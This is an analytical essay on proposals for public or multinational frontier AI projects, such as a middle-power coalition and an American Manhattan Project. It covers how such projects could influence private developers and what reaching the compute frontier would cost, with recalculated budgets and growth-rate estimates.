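In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. According to Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, nobody in Washington had seriously considered how this would affect allied countries that used the model. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he describes what it would take for the middle powers to build a frontier model of their own. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth and talent to act jointly in AI. Theirs would be a single project only within their coalition, since American and Chinese developers would continue their own work.

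Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. They would invite the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, but he doubts any of the three would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. The project might cost $500 billion over four years, and the members' governments would pay most of it. Those governments would own the resulting laboratory and could later sell part of it to private investors.

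The project would buy roughly half of the coalition's AI sector, including staff, data and technology from companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere. It would largely ignore how those companies were organised, because Leicht thinks leading researchers see them as having failed to reach the frontier. A small group of exceptional founders would run it like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior politician, with expert staff, as its "project czar" to tell the project when it risked conflicting with an essential policy and to explain its work at home. The czars would stay out of technical operations, to protect the researchers from bureaucracy. Leicht doesn't say how a government could make the founders delay a model for more safety tests, so member governments might have less day-to-day leverage than their ownership shares suggest.

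The coalition would first recruit the founders, who would recruit everyone else. The project would rent chips and take over public supercomputers while it built its own data centres. Within months of opening the first data centre, it might have a model slightly behind the best. If all went well, it might have a frontier model within about two years of the project's launch. It would not start with a cautious pilot like Belfield's. Leicht argues that a model a few months behind would be of little use if Washington kept the best models for itself, and that if it did not, countries could simply import them. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that he expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost.

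The plan is most vulnerable to the United States, which could stop Nvidia from selling chips to the project. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield," in which the coalition would respond by withholding the chipmaking machines and raw materials that American AI also needs. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby to keep the trade open. He calls this a highly risky bet, since it would use up bargaining power that could otherwise help the middle powers get access to American models.

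Washington could also persuade members to leave one at a time, for instance by offering one large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, each member would commit money and infrastructure that it could not withdraw, and would lose its stake if it left early. A government with $50 billion in the project would stay if leaving were worth $20 billion to it, but a threat to its trade or defence could easily outweigh the $50 billion. A strict penalty for leaving would also make some governments more reluctant to join.

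Leicht himself concludes, "In the real world, none of this will happen." He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the rich democracies could afford the project together, but that probably no treasury would happily pay its share now. In *Import Imperatives* he warns against thinking that middle powers should build their own models "at all costs". For now, he would rather they hosted data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access to the same models American customers get.

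Others also prefer smaller steps. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no coalition of middle powers could match American companies' spending, and that these countries should concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control matters more than cost. The blogger guywj suggests in *The Future's Not Set* that they first form a coalition and bargain for access, using the machines and materials that the coercion shield relies on. If that failed, they could still build. This order seems more sensible, because the coalition would find out whether its members could hold together under American pressure before spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

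### An American Manhattan Project

In *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American AI laboratories would "voluntarily" merge between late 2026 and 2028. He put the word in quotation marks, evidently because he expected the government to apply some pressure. He thought a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories, would first persuade Washington that AI was becoming a decisive weapon.

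He did not think the government would have to take over the companies outright. The laboratories, cloud providers and government might form a joint venture, in which the companies worked for the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Close allies would contribute talent and industry. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up building their own superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian products.

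Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, but he also argues that no other arrangement would be sane. He does not want a CEO to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he doubts that a company could keep Chinese spies out. He also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if the situation changed every week. He isn't confident, though, that a government project would be competent.

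The period he named has only just begun. The shutdown of Fable 5 bears out his prediction that national security officials would take a close interest in frontier models. It is weaker evidence for a merger, because the government used export controls, a power it already had, and the company remained private. If officials can get what they want this way, they have less reason to attempt something as difficult as merging several rival companies.

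In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to proposing such a project. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, this was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations. The Commission also wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so despite the name, the companies would have kept their laboratories and worked for the government as contractors. The government could have written safety conditions into the contracts, but the program's stated purpose was to reach AGI first.

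The Commission has since had other priorities. A new federal body for economic statecraft topped its 2025 list of recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, 2026, contains 30 recommendations, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes the report's focus as AI, chips and data security. The Commission's own short list of topics includes "the AI tech stack" but not an AGI programme, though one could still be among the 30 recommendations. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by Commission staff, gives a possible reason for a change of emphasis, namely that China could gain an advantage by using open models throughout its factories and collecting the data they generate, even if American controls kept it from training the largest models.

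The Trump administration has applied the Manhattan Project comparison to a quite different project. In November 2025 the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* announced a Department of Energy effort of comparable urgency and ambition. The department was to link its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for science and run experiments with them. For example, a model might propose a new battery material, and a robotic laboratory would make and test it.

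The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in science, like Europe's RAISE, and it too gives the government little leverage over frontier developers. The order does not merge companies, limit what they may build, or set up a government laboratory to compete with them at the frontier. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, which take part as partners and suppliers. The order provided no new money and set an August 2026 deadline for showing that the platform worked on at least one scientific problem.

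The table compares the six designs for a single project or something close to it.

| Design | Members | Private frontier developers | Main purpose | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | US-led coalition of countries and companies, eventually worldwide | Merge gradually by agreement | Safe civilian AI with widely shared benefits | Weights and perhaps some methods secret, otherwise open |
| Belfield | United States, allied democracies and Western companies | Join, or lose access to the newest chips | Safer development with a clear lead over rivals | High security, with some information shared with rivals |
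| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state that signs the treaty | May not train large models; single-purpose AI continues | Preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI | Very high |
| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia at first | Coalition buys the useful parts of its own companies; American and Chinese ones continue | Frontier AI that Washington cannot cut off | Project public, with protection from members' security services |
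| Aschenbrenner | United States with close allies | Merge under government pressure, then sell civilian products later | Military lead and control of superintelligence | Very high |
| The Commission's 2024 recommendation | United States | Work under government contracts | Reaching AGI before China | Not specified |

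## How could a public project influence companies that do not need its money?

Owning an AI laboratory does not give a government authority over other laboratories, so to change how private companies behave, it has to connect its project to something they want or cannot avoid. The government could absorb the companies or shut them out of frontier work, offer them membership on certain terms, stop depending on them as suppliers, or use what its researchers learn to write better rules.

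### Absorbing companies or shutting them out

A government would have the most control if it absorbed the leading companies or stopped them from doing frontier work, because nobody within its reach would then do that work outside the project. An essay in TIME defends the strictest version, MAGIC's worldwide monopoly, by comparing advanced AI with lethal pathogens. Governments ban research on engineering such pathogens or confine it to high-containment laboratories, while ordinary regulators supervise most drug research. A narrow ban can therefore coexist with a large industry. But a ban on frontier work would cover the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, while drug companies don't depend on engineered pathogens for their income.

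The US government might be able to stop companies from training frontier models without passing a ban. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities for the same purpose. If the government took enough chips and data-centre capacity for its own project, no one else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shareholders and existing models. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but notes that experts dispute whether it is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

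The government would also have to pay for what it ordered. Four companies alone plan to spend more than $700 billion this year, much of it on this kind of equipment. The Act also applies only where American law does. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a project by Belfield that would apply a similar idea to whole countries. An international agency would let a country accumulate large amounts of compute only if the country made a verifiable commitment to safe practices, and restrictions on chip imports would enforce the rule.

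A government with this much power over companies could order them to follow its safety rules and leave them in business, so the laboratory is not the source of the leverage. The laboratory does give the researchers somewhere to continue their work, which means the country could close private frontier programmes without giving up the technology. A legislature might accept that more readily than a plain ban, but it would then depend entirely on the public project's competence.

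### Terms of membership

A company that is free to refuse will join a public project only if membership is worth more to it than obeying the rules costs. If *B* is the value of everything it receives, and *c* is again the cost of compliance, it joins only if

*B* > *c*.

This is the same as the condition for accepting a grant, except that *B* can include things other than money, which frontier developers can raise elsewhere.

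Suppose the project required a company with revenue of $65 billion a year to delay a new model by a month for extra tests. The company takes in about $5.4 billion a month, which is the most revenue it could lose during the delay. The real loss would almost certainly be much smaller, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, the company would lose about $540 million in revenue. Two things would reduce this loss: some customers would buy a month later, and the company would save the computing costs of serving the others.

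But if a competitor released a better model during that month, customers might switch to it and not come back when the delay ended. Losing a tenth of its revenue for a year would cost the company $6.5 billion, and investors might be less willing to fund its next data centre.

A public project would struggle to match sums like these in cash, but it could offer companies other things. The Centre for Future Generations' proposed laboratory would have €10–12 billion a year, roughly two months of this company's revenue, and would spend most of it on data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest giving trusted companies licences to models that are too risky to release openly, in return for help funding the research. The laboratory could rent out spare chips and share intellectual property with companies that contributed money, staff or data. Pataki and Reddel also suggest dividends from models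 that the laboratory commercialises.

A drug company or a small software firm might value these offers highly. A frontier developer probably already has better models and more chips. It would also have little say over the rules, since Petropoulos and colleagues give private partners only an advisory role. Membership would be even less attractive to American companies, because the United States is not a proposed founding member and businesses from non-member countries could join only certain programmes, under strict security rules.

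A national government can offer companies protection from foreign states and permission to export, which they cannot easily buy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that preventing a determined foreign state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. Brundage suggests that location trackers and similar features could let Nvidia sell advanced chips to some countries where the United States now forbids it. At present, the United States must often either block a sale or trust the buyer's written promise. Offering protection and export permission could make *B* large without a large payment.

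Benefits such as security and chips may be less useful for enforcing the project's rules once a company has joined. A government that protected a company's weights from Chinese spies would hesitate to withdraw that protection over a missed safety test, because the theft would hurt the government too. Petropoulos and colleagues propose disciplining member countries by suspending their votes, restricting their access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases, expelling them. A project could treat companies similarly, but it could take away only benefits they had yet to receive. A company that relied on the project for chips every month would therefore lose much more by leaving than one that had already learned its partners' methods.

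How much a company would lose by joining also depends on what its competitors do. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate pausing development of bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to do so. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Robert Wright's newsletter.

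It matters that *all* the other companies take part, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are five equally strong companies, and one that delays a model loses $1 billion of business to each competitor that doesn't. Membership of a public project is worth $3 billion to each company, and complying with its rules costs $0.5 billion apart from any lost business. A company would refuse to join alone because it would lose $4 billion to its competitors. If all five joined, none would lose business to the others and each would be $2.5 billion better off. But once four had joined, the fifth could gain $4 billion by staying out and taking $1 billion from each of them, compared with $2.5 billion from joining.

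Brundage suggests contracts that take effect only once enough companies have signed. These would solve this problem if all five companies had to sign, because a company that refused would get neither the benefits of membership nor its competitors' customers. With a lower threshold, each company might hold back in the hope that others would sign. But requiring all five signatures would let any one company block the agreement.

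### How much would the rules cover?

In another invented example, five private developers have one unit of compute each and a public laboratory has 0.2 units, making 5.2 in total. The rules cover the laboratory and any developer that joins, so their reach depends on who joins.

| Private developers that join | Compute under the rules | Share of the total |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.2 | 4% |
| One | 1.2 | 23% |
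| Two | 2.2 | 42% |
| Three | 3.2 | 62% |
| Four | 4.2 | 81% |
| All five | 5.2 | 100% |

Even 0.2 units would be a high estimate for a laboratory like EFAI, which may get the equivalent of about 11,400 chips. Petropoulos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that private developers such as OpenAI were building clusters with more than 100,000 advanced chips.

Coverage is only a rough guide to safety. If four of five developers joined, the fifth might still have the most capable model or the weakest precautions. Brundage accepts that developers outside his project would limit how long the project could slow down, depending on how many there were and how good they were. He expects member countries to track these developers through surveillance and espionage.

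The project could still have an effect if only some developers joined. If two developers pooled their compute with the laboratory, together they would have 2.2 units, against one for each competitor. That might give them enough of a lead to spend longer testing a model, even though the rules would cover less than half of all compute. But pooling compute is a much larger commitment than accepting a test. Brundage also suggests looser arrangements, such as observer status, so that a company does not have to choose between full membership and none.

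### Depending less on private suppliers

Governments also buy AI, and it is hard for them to punish a supplier they cannot replace. Suppose a country's hospitals rely on one company's model, and the company refuses to let outsiders test the next version. The health ministry could threaten to cancel the contract, but the hospitals would suffer without an adequate replacement. A public model would make the threat more credible, even if it were not the best available, as long as it was good enough to keep the hospitals running.

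European advocates talk more about security of supply than about disciplining companies. Pataki and Reddel quote a warning from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, that Europe could become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad". Ursula von der Leyen said at a news conference on November 30, 2026, that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. At the same event, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI presented a plan that would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent.

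Europe would still depend on its suppliers if it used more computing capacity to run American models. Even a European model would probably need chips designed by American companies, such as EFAI's partner AMD. Washington's shutdown of Fable 5 in June showed that a foreign government, and not only the company that makes a model, can cut off access to it. Protecting against a government cutoff requires a wider range of alternatives than protecting against a cutoff by a single company.

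Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab shows how a public project can deepen this dependence. It will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government has committed £100 million to it. OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide £100 million in credits for their models, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, and Google DeepMind will provide access to its own. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the laboratory may do valuable work with them. But if the government came into conflict with the companies over a safety rule, it would have to consider the effect on a laboratory that relied on their models.

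A public alternative mainly reduces the harm a dispute does to the government. It does less to increase the harm to the company, which might lose one country's public contracts but keep its customers elsewhere. A threat to exclude the company from the whole EU market would be much stronger, but it would be believable only if a public model served both hospitals and businesses, which would make the model much more expensive to run. A public model might also put pressure on companies by competing with them, as the publicly funded Human Genome Project did with a private company, but a company could respond by working faster rather than more carefully.

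### Knowing enough to regulate

A regulator also needs to know what to ask for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their plans and the results of any tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. But according to Hastings-Woodhouse, the order never required them to run particular tests or to report when particular capabilities appeared. A company that tested little could have had little to disclose. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

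People who had trained large models could help write more precise rules. For example, if a company claimed that a proposed test would take six months, but a public laboratory had run it on a similar model in three weeks, the regulator would have good reason to insist on the test. The laboratory's researchers would also know which measurements a developer already collects during training and could hand over with little extra work.

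Governments can acquire some of this expertise without building frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests private companies' models, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, which prints the pound figures as euros). Reid calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models, and says Britain aims to be an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulation.

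A public laboratory that trained its own models could learn things that are harder to discover by testing a finished model. For instance, it could train two versions on different data and see which behaved more reliably. No company could withdraw its access to those models. But its knowledge would become less useful as it fell further behind the leading developers. Companies could ignore even good findings until a regulator or legislature turned them into rules.

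### The feasible versions and their limits

A critic writing on LessWrong argued in 2026 that a "CERN for AI" could mean three things: a pause in private development combined with a merger of the leading companies, a new laboratory that tries to catch up with them, or a centre for safety research. The critic blames unsafe AI on weak enforcement rather than a shortage of research.

The critic would support a pause and merger if they were on offer, but doesn't expect rival chief executives to agree. Even Mistral, which is well behind the frontier, would resist being absorbed. A catch-up laboratory is easier to set up, but without a pause the leaders would stay ahead and have no reason to follow its rules. A safety research centre is also feasible, but in the critic's view it would not give companies a reason to be careful. The critic would prefer a treaty that limited dangerous AI, followed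 by an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, although Lawfare notes that the agency has had well-documented difficulties.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a public laboratory would restrain its competitors just by existing. In the coverage example, a merger would bring all the compute under the rules, while a laboratory that nobody joined would cover only 4 per cent. The objection is weaker against partial membership, which could cover much of the field without a full merger. It also assumes that a laboratory can matter only by imposing rules.

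Supporters of a parallel laboratory can reply that research lowers the cost of safety. Petropoulos and colleagues want their laboratory to reserve at least a quarter of its compute and staff spending for foundational research. They think the effort could be worthwhile even if only about one in ten programmes met its goal. Pataki and Reddel, citing RAND, argue that a newcomer could quickly overtake the leading companies in safety research because those companies invest far more in capability.

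If a public project found a cheap way to make models more reliable, companies might adopt it without joining the project, because customers want reliable models. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a Deloitte finding that organisations that consider AI results reliable are 24 per cent more likely to use the technology. If the method were too expensive for companies to adopt voluntarily, a government could at least show that it worked before requiring it. Petropoulos and colleagues also want the laboratory's safety policy to set an example and start a "race to the top". They note that when they wrote, the most advanced policies were voluntary and companies had led in producing them.

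The research could also help with the enforcement that the critic wants. The critic agrees that limits on AI matter only if someone can check whether developers obey them. Petropoulos and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware as a possible research project because it could help verify that people are using AI chips responsibly. When Brundage wrote his plan, he knew of no government or company that had made such security features a major priority. A public laboratory could develop them without having to match the largest models.

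This reply is most convincing for methods that improve a company's product or make its work easier to check. It doesn't address precautions that only cost the company money, such as delaying a model for a month while competitors release theirs. The company needs to know that its competitors must wait too, and a small public laboratory cannot force them to.

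## What would it cost to reach and stay at the frontier?

To build frontier models, or to give companies a good reason to join, a public laboratory needs roughly as much compute as those companies have. Compute would also make up most of the laboratory's costs, and the hardware goes out of date quickly.

### The 2024 budget, line by line

Juijn and colleagues budgeted €31.5 billion over three years for the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory, which they wanted to compete with the leading companies by 2026. They published the budget in enough detail for others to check. The largest item is 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each containing two AI chips. The table lists their assumptions, their figure for each item and a recalculated figure.

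| Item | Assumptions | Their figure (€bn) | Recalculated (€bn) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chips | 200,000 units at €65,000 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Networking | 28% of chip cost within racks, 15% between racks | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Buildings, cooling, power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour for three years | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 | 4.5 |
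| Other operations | Lump sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 31.5 | 31.5 |

The energy figure of €1.5 billion looks like a mistake. Equipment drawing 470 megawatts for all 26,280 hours of the three years would use 12.35 billion kilowatt-hours. Juijn and colleagues assume that it runs at 80 per cent of capacity and that cooling and other overheads add 25 per cent, but these adjustments cancel exactly (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). At their price of €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, the bill is €0.86 billion. A bill of €1.5 billion would require a price of about €0.12, which they may have used without saying so. Their networking figure is about €0.6 billion too low, so the two errors nearly cancel and correcting both would barely change the total.

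The price of chips affects the total far more than the price of electricity. A 10 per cent rise in chip prices would add almost €1.9 billion, about twice as much as doubling the electricity price, partly because networking is calculated as a percentage of the chip cost. Chips, networking and buildings together make up 80 per cent of the total. Staff account for 14 per cent, if the assumed salaries are high enough to hire the right people.

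The budget is a range of €30–35 billion, but it has no separate allowance for delays or overruns. It also covers only one generation of chips.

### Prices and competitors since 2024

The same equipment would probably cost slightly less today. A forum comment, *spending tens of billions of dollars to build clusters*, estimates that a data centre with this generation of chips costs about $4 million to build per rack of 72 chips. At that rate, the laboratory's 400,000 chips would fill about 5,600 racks and cost $22 billion, compared with roughly €25 billion for chips, networking and buildings in the 2024 budget. This is one person's informal estimate, and a new customer might not get such terms. In May 2026, *Our latest work*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, noted that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

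But this equipment would no longer put the laboratory level with its competitors. When Juijn and colleagues wrote, xAI had just switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that Colossus used around 300 megawatts and described it as the largest known AI supercomputer at the time. The European laboratory would have had more power, at 470 megawatts, but spread over as many as five campuses.

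In September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation by power capacity, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's ranking. The whole European laboratory would have half that power, or somewhat over 60 per cent if the laboratory's cooling is included. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, estimates in a plan that by the end of 2026 two American sites with a combined 2.4 gigawatts will have more AI capacity than all of Europe, according to Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China*. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so the laboratory would be further behind in compute than in electricity.

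Private spending has risen even faster. Juijn and colleagues contrasted Europe's plans with the $19 billion that Microsoft was then spending on data centres every quarter. The five largest spenders now spend the equivalent of the laboratory's three-year budget in about two weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the world's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

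### What Europe has on offer

The 2024 design has 35 times as many chips as the roughly 11,400 whose output EFAI may receive. LUMI, the EU's shared supercomputer in Finland, alone had 11,912 AI chips of an older type in 2024.

The 2024 budget also gives a rough value for EFAI's 100 million chip-hours a year. Excluding staff, it comes to €27 billion for 400,000 chips over three years, or about €2.60 per chip-hour. At that rate, EFAI would receive computing worth about €260 million a year, or less if the governments supply older chips. That would pay for serious research on small and medium-sized models, but not for a frontier model.

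The EU's gigafactories would come closer in size. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* describes four sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000. Together they would have 220,000 to 600,000 chips, a range that includes the 2024 design's 400,000. But seven separate consortia would run them for many customers. A laboratory that wanted to train one very large model would have to persuade several consortia to turn those customers away, and its chips would still be too far apart to work together efficiently.

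### Why the bill recurs

A laboratory could buy 400,000 chips, match the best private models, and be well behind a year later because its competitors had bought more. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a laboratory that matches them today but adds no compute will face competitors using five times as much after one year and 25 times as much after two. With fourfold growth, they will be using 16 times as much after two years.

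Cost grows more slowly than compute because chips improve. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, spending has to grow by 4.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.5-fold. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* gives the same rate for the cost of developing a frontier model. It adds, citing Epoch AI, that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a laboratory that spent €1 billion on its first frontier model would need €3.5 billion for an equally competitive one a year later, €12 billion the year after that, and €43 billion in the fourth year.

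This makes delay expensive. Juijn and colleagues wanted their laboratory to be competitive by 2026. If the money arrived two years later, and the cost of a competitive cluster had risen 3.5-fold each year, their €25 billion of equipment would have become about €300 billion. The forum comment on rack prices gives a similar estimate for a training run in 2028 with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. The run would need about 30,000 racks of a later Nvidia design, at perhaps $12 million each, or $360 billion in total. Leicht's figure of $500 billion for a middle-power project is of the same order of magnitude. All three figures depend on rapid growth continuing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

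### How reliable is the growth rate?

The past growth rate of frontier training compute is fairly well established. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, interviewed in AXRP's episode *37* (2024), co-wrote a study that found it growing four- to fivefold a year. Other figures are consistent with this. Juijn and colleagues say that the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as much compute as the largest of 2010, which is growth of almost sixfold a year. Berg and Ho's estimates imply growth of about 4.6-fold a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so the figures for individual models are outsiders' estimates.

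Continued growth is much less certain. According to Epoch AI's analysis of lead times, data centres of more than a gigawatt usually take years to build. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, was expected to take four to five years. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two. A company can't avoid these delays simply by paying more.

The world's supply of chips could also limit growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so for a while their compute can grow faster than the total supply as they take a larger share. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. With spending already near $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks speeding up production enough to sustain the trend would require dramatic economic changes.

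A slowdown in the growth of frontier compute would help a public laboratory a great deal. If frontier compute only doubled each year, a laboratory that bought no more compute would fall behind by a factor of four after two years, instead of a factor of 25, and might stay useful for most purposes between purchases. But it would still have to keep buying. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the trend at the time of its analysis continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

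### Could better methods make it cheaper?

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In the AXRP interview, Sevilla said the compute needed falls roughly threefold each year. He mentioned that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just trained a model equivalent to GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost around $100,000 in 2019. By that estimate, the cost fell about 140-fold in five years, or about 2.7-fold a year, though cheaper chips probably account for part of the drop.

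If better methods reduce the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of three each year, a laboratory could reproduce the world's best model two years later with about a ninth of the original compute. That helps with research that doesn't need the newest models, but it doesn't help the laboratory keep up with its competitors, who use the better methods too. A laboratory with one twenty-fifth of its competitors' compute would need methods about three years ahead of theirs to make up the difference.

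The laboratory could also concentrate on research that the companies neglect. Juijn and colleagues suggest three to ten programmes on ideas such as systems that can be mathematically proven to stay within set limits, or systems that combine learning from data with explicit logical rules. Research on a new idea can begin with relatively few chips, but the most promising idea would still have to be scaled up to compete, so the laboratory would again need a large budget if the research succeeded.

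Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, is trying a cheap version of this. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* reports that the agency will spend €125 million over two years to create up to three European frontier laboratories. SPRIND tells applicants to leapfrog OpenAI with a new kind of system rather than try to catch up. The competition costs 0.4 per cent of the 2024 laboratory's budget, and the winners could receive up to €1 billion in further funding. The state loses little if all the teams fail. If one succeeds, it will need far more than €1 billion to build at the frontier, and private investors could well provide most of that money and own most of the laboratory.

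Under Snabe's plan, Europe would focus less on the largest models and more on AI for industry, where it already has engineering expertise and good data. This would be cheaper and might be better for the European economy, but it would give European governments little influence over how American companies build frontier models.

### What could the United States afford?

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated how much compute an American national project could gather. They imagined the government combining the private sector's compute and spending as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at their peaks. Because they wanted to find the physical limits, they assumed ample money and political support. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

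At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), which Berg and Ho convert to about $122 billion a year today. NASA received 0.8 per cent at the height of Apollo, or about $244 billion. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts both programmes at about 0.4 per cent a year, or $100 billion. The Apollo figures may differ because Berg and Ho count NASA's whole budget in its peak year. The two articles agree on the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, but Berg and Ho's dollar figure is higher because they use a larger, more recent GDP.

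Their main calculation used the higher figure, $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in total. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware and assumed that a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. All the chips would then train one model for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, performing 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, they projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a chip Nvidia introduced before the GB200) and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline estimate, between these two results, was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. They thought this would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend.

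Berg and Ho do not expect electricity to be the main obstacle. They calculate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and that new gas-fired plants due in 2027 could supply it. Their estimate may be too low. They reduce the power requirement to 40 per cent, apparently because chips reach only that share of their maximum speed in training, but a chip still draws a good deal of power while waiting for data. Without that reduction the project would need 18.5 gigawatts, and the true requirement probably lies between the two figures.

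They also point to risks that money can't remove. A war over Taiwan might lead the government to start such a project, but the war would cut off much of the chip supply. Very large training runs also need a series of smaller trial runs first, and engineers can't do all of these at once.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now plan to invest about three times NASA's peak share of GDP in 2026, roughly what Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years. Only part of that will go towards training new models, but a government that matched the Apollo programme's spending as a share of GDP would no longer outspend the companies it wanted to overtake.

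The compute that companies already have therefore matters more than the new money. Berg and Ho estimate that merging it under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before and move it about a year ahead. A single project of the kind Brundage or Aschenbrenner describes would get this advantage. A parallel laboratory would have to compete with the companies for all its chips, and buying on that scale would push up prices.

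### Who would pay in Europe?

EU governments and the European Parliament are negotiating the Union's budget for 2028–2034. In November 2026, 59 founders and scientists from all 27 member states signed a letter asking for a large, dedicated AI allocation, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They warned that whatever the EU leaves out of this budget will not exist before 2035. They complained of "featherweight budgets" but gave no figure. They asked for science-led AI institutes funded jointly by the EU and member states, which is closer to a network of research centres than to one frontier laboratory.

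The largest new sum under discussion is about €50 billion for a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission proposed on November 25. The fund would buy stakes in European companies working on AI, quantum computing and other technologies the EU considers critical. It would be ten times the size of the existing Scaleup Europe Fund, according to Tech.eu's *EU proposes €50BN equity fund to support quantum and essential sovereign tech* (2026). TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund* reports that the Commission has not yet allocated any money to the fund but intends it to be running by the start of 2028.

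The fund's final size depends on the budget talks. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo.Net, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called €50 billion a "starting point". It also reports that the Commission estimates technological independence would need about €500 billion in wider investment, and hopes that public money will attract private capital.

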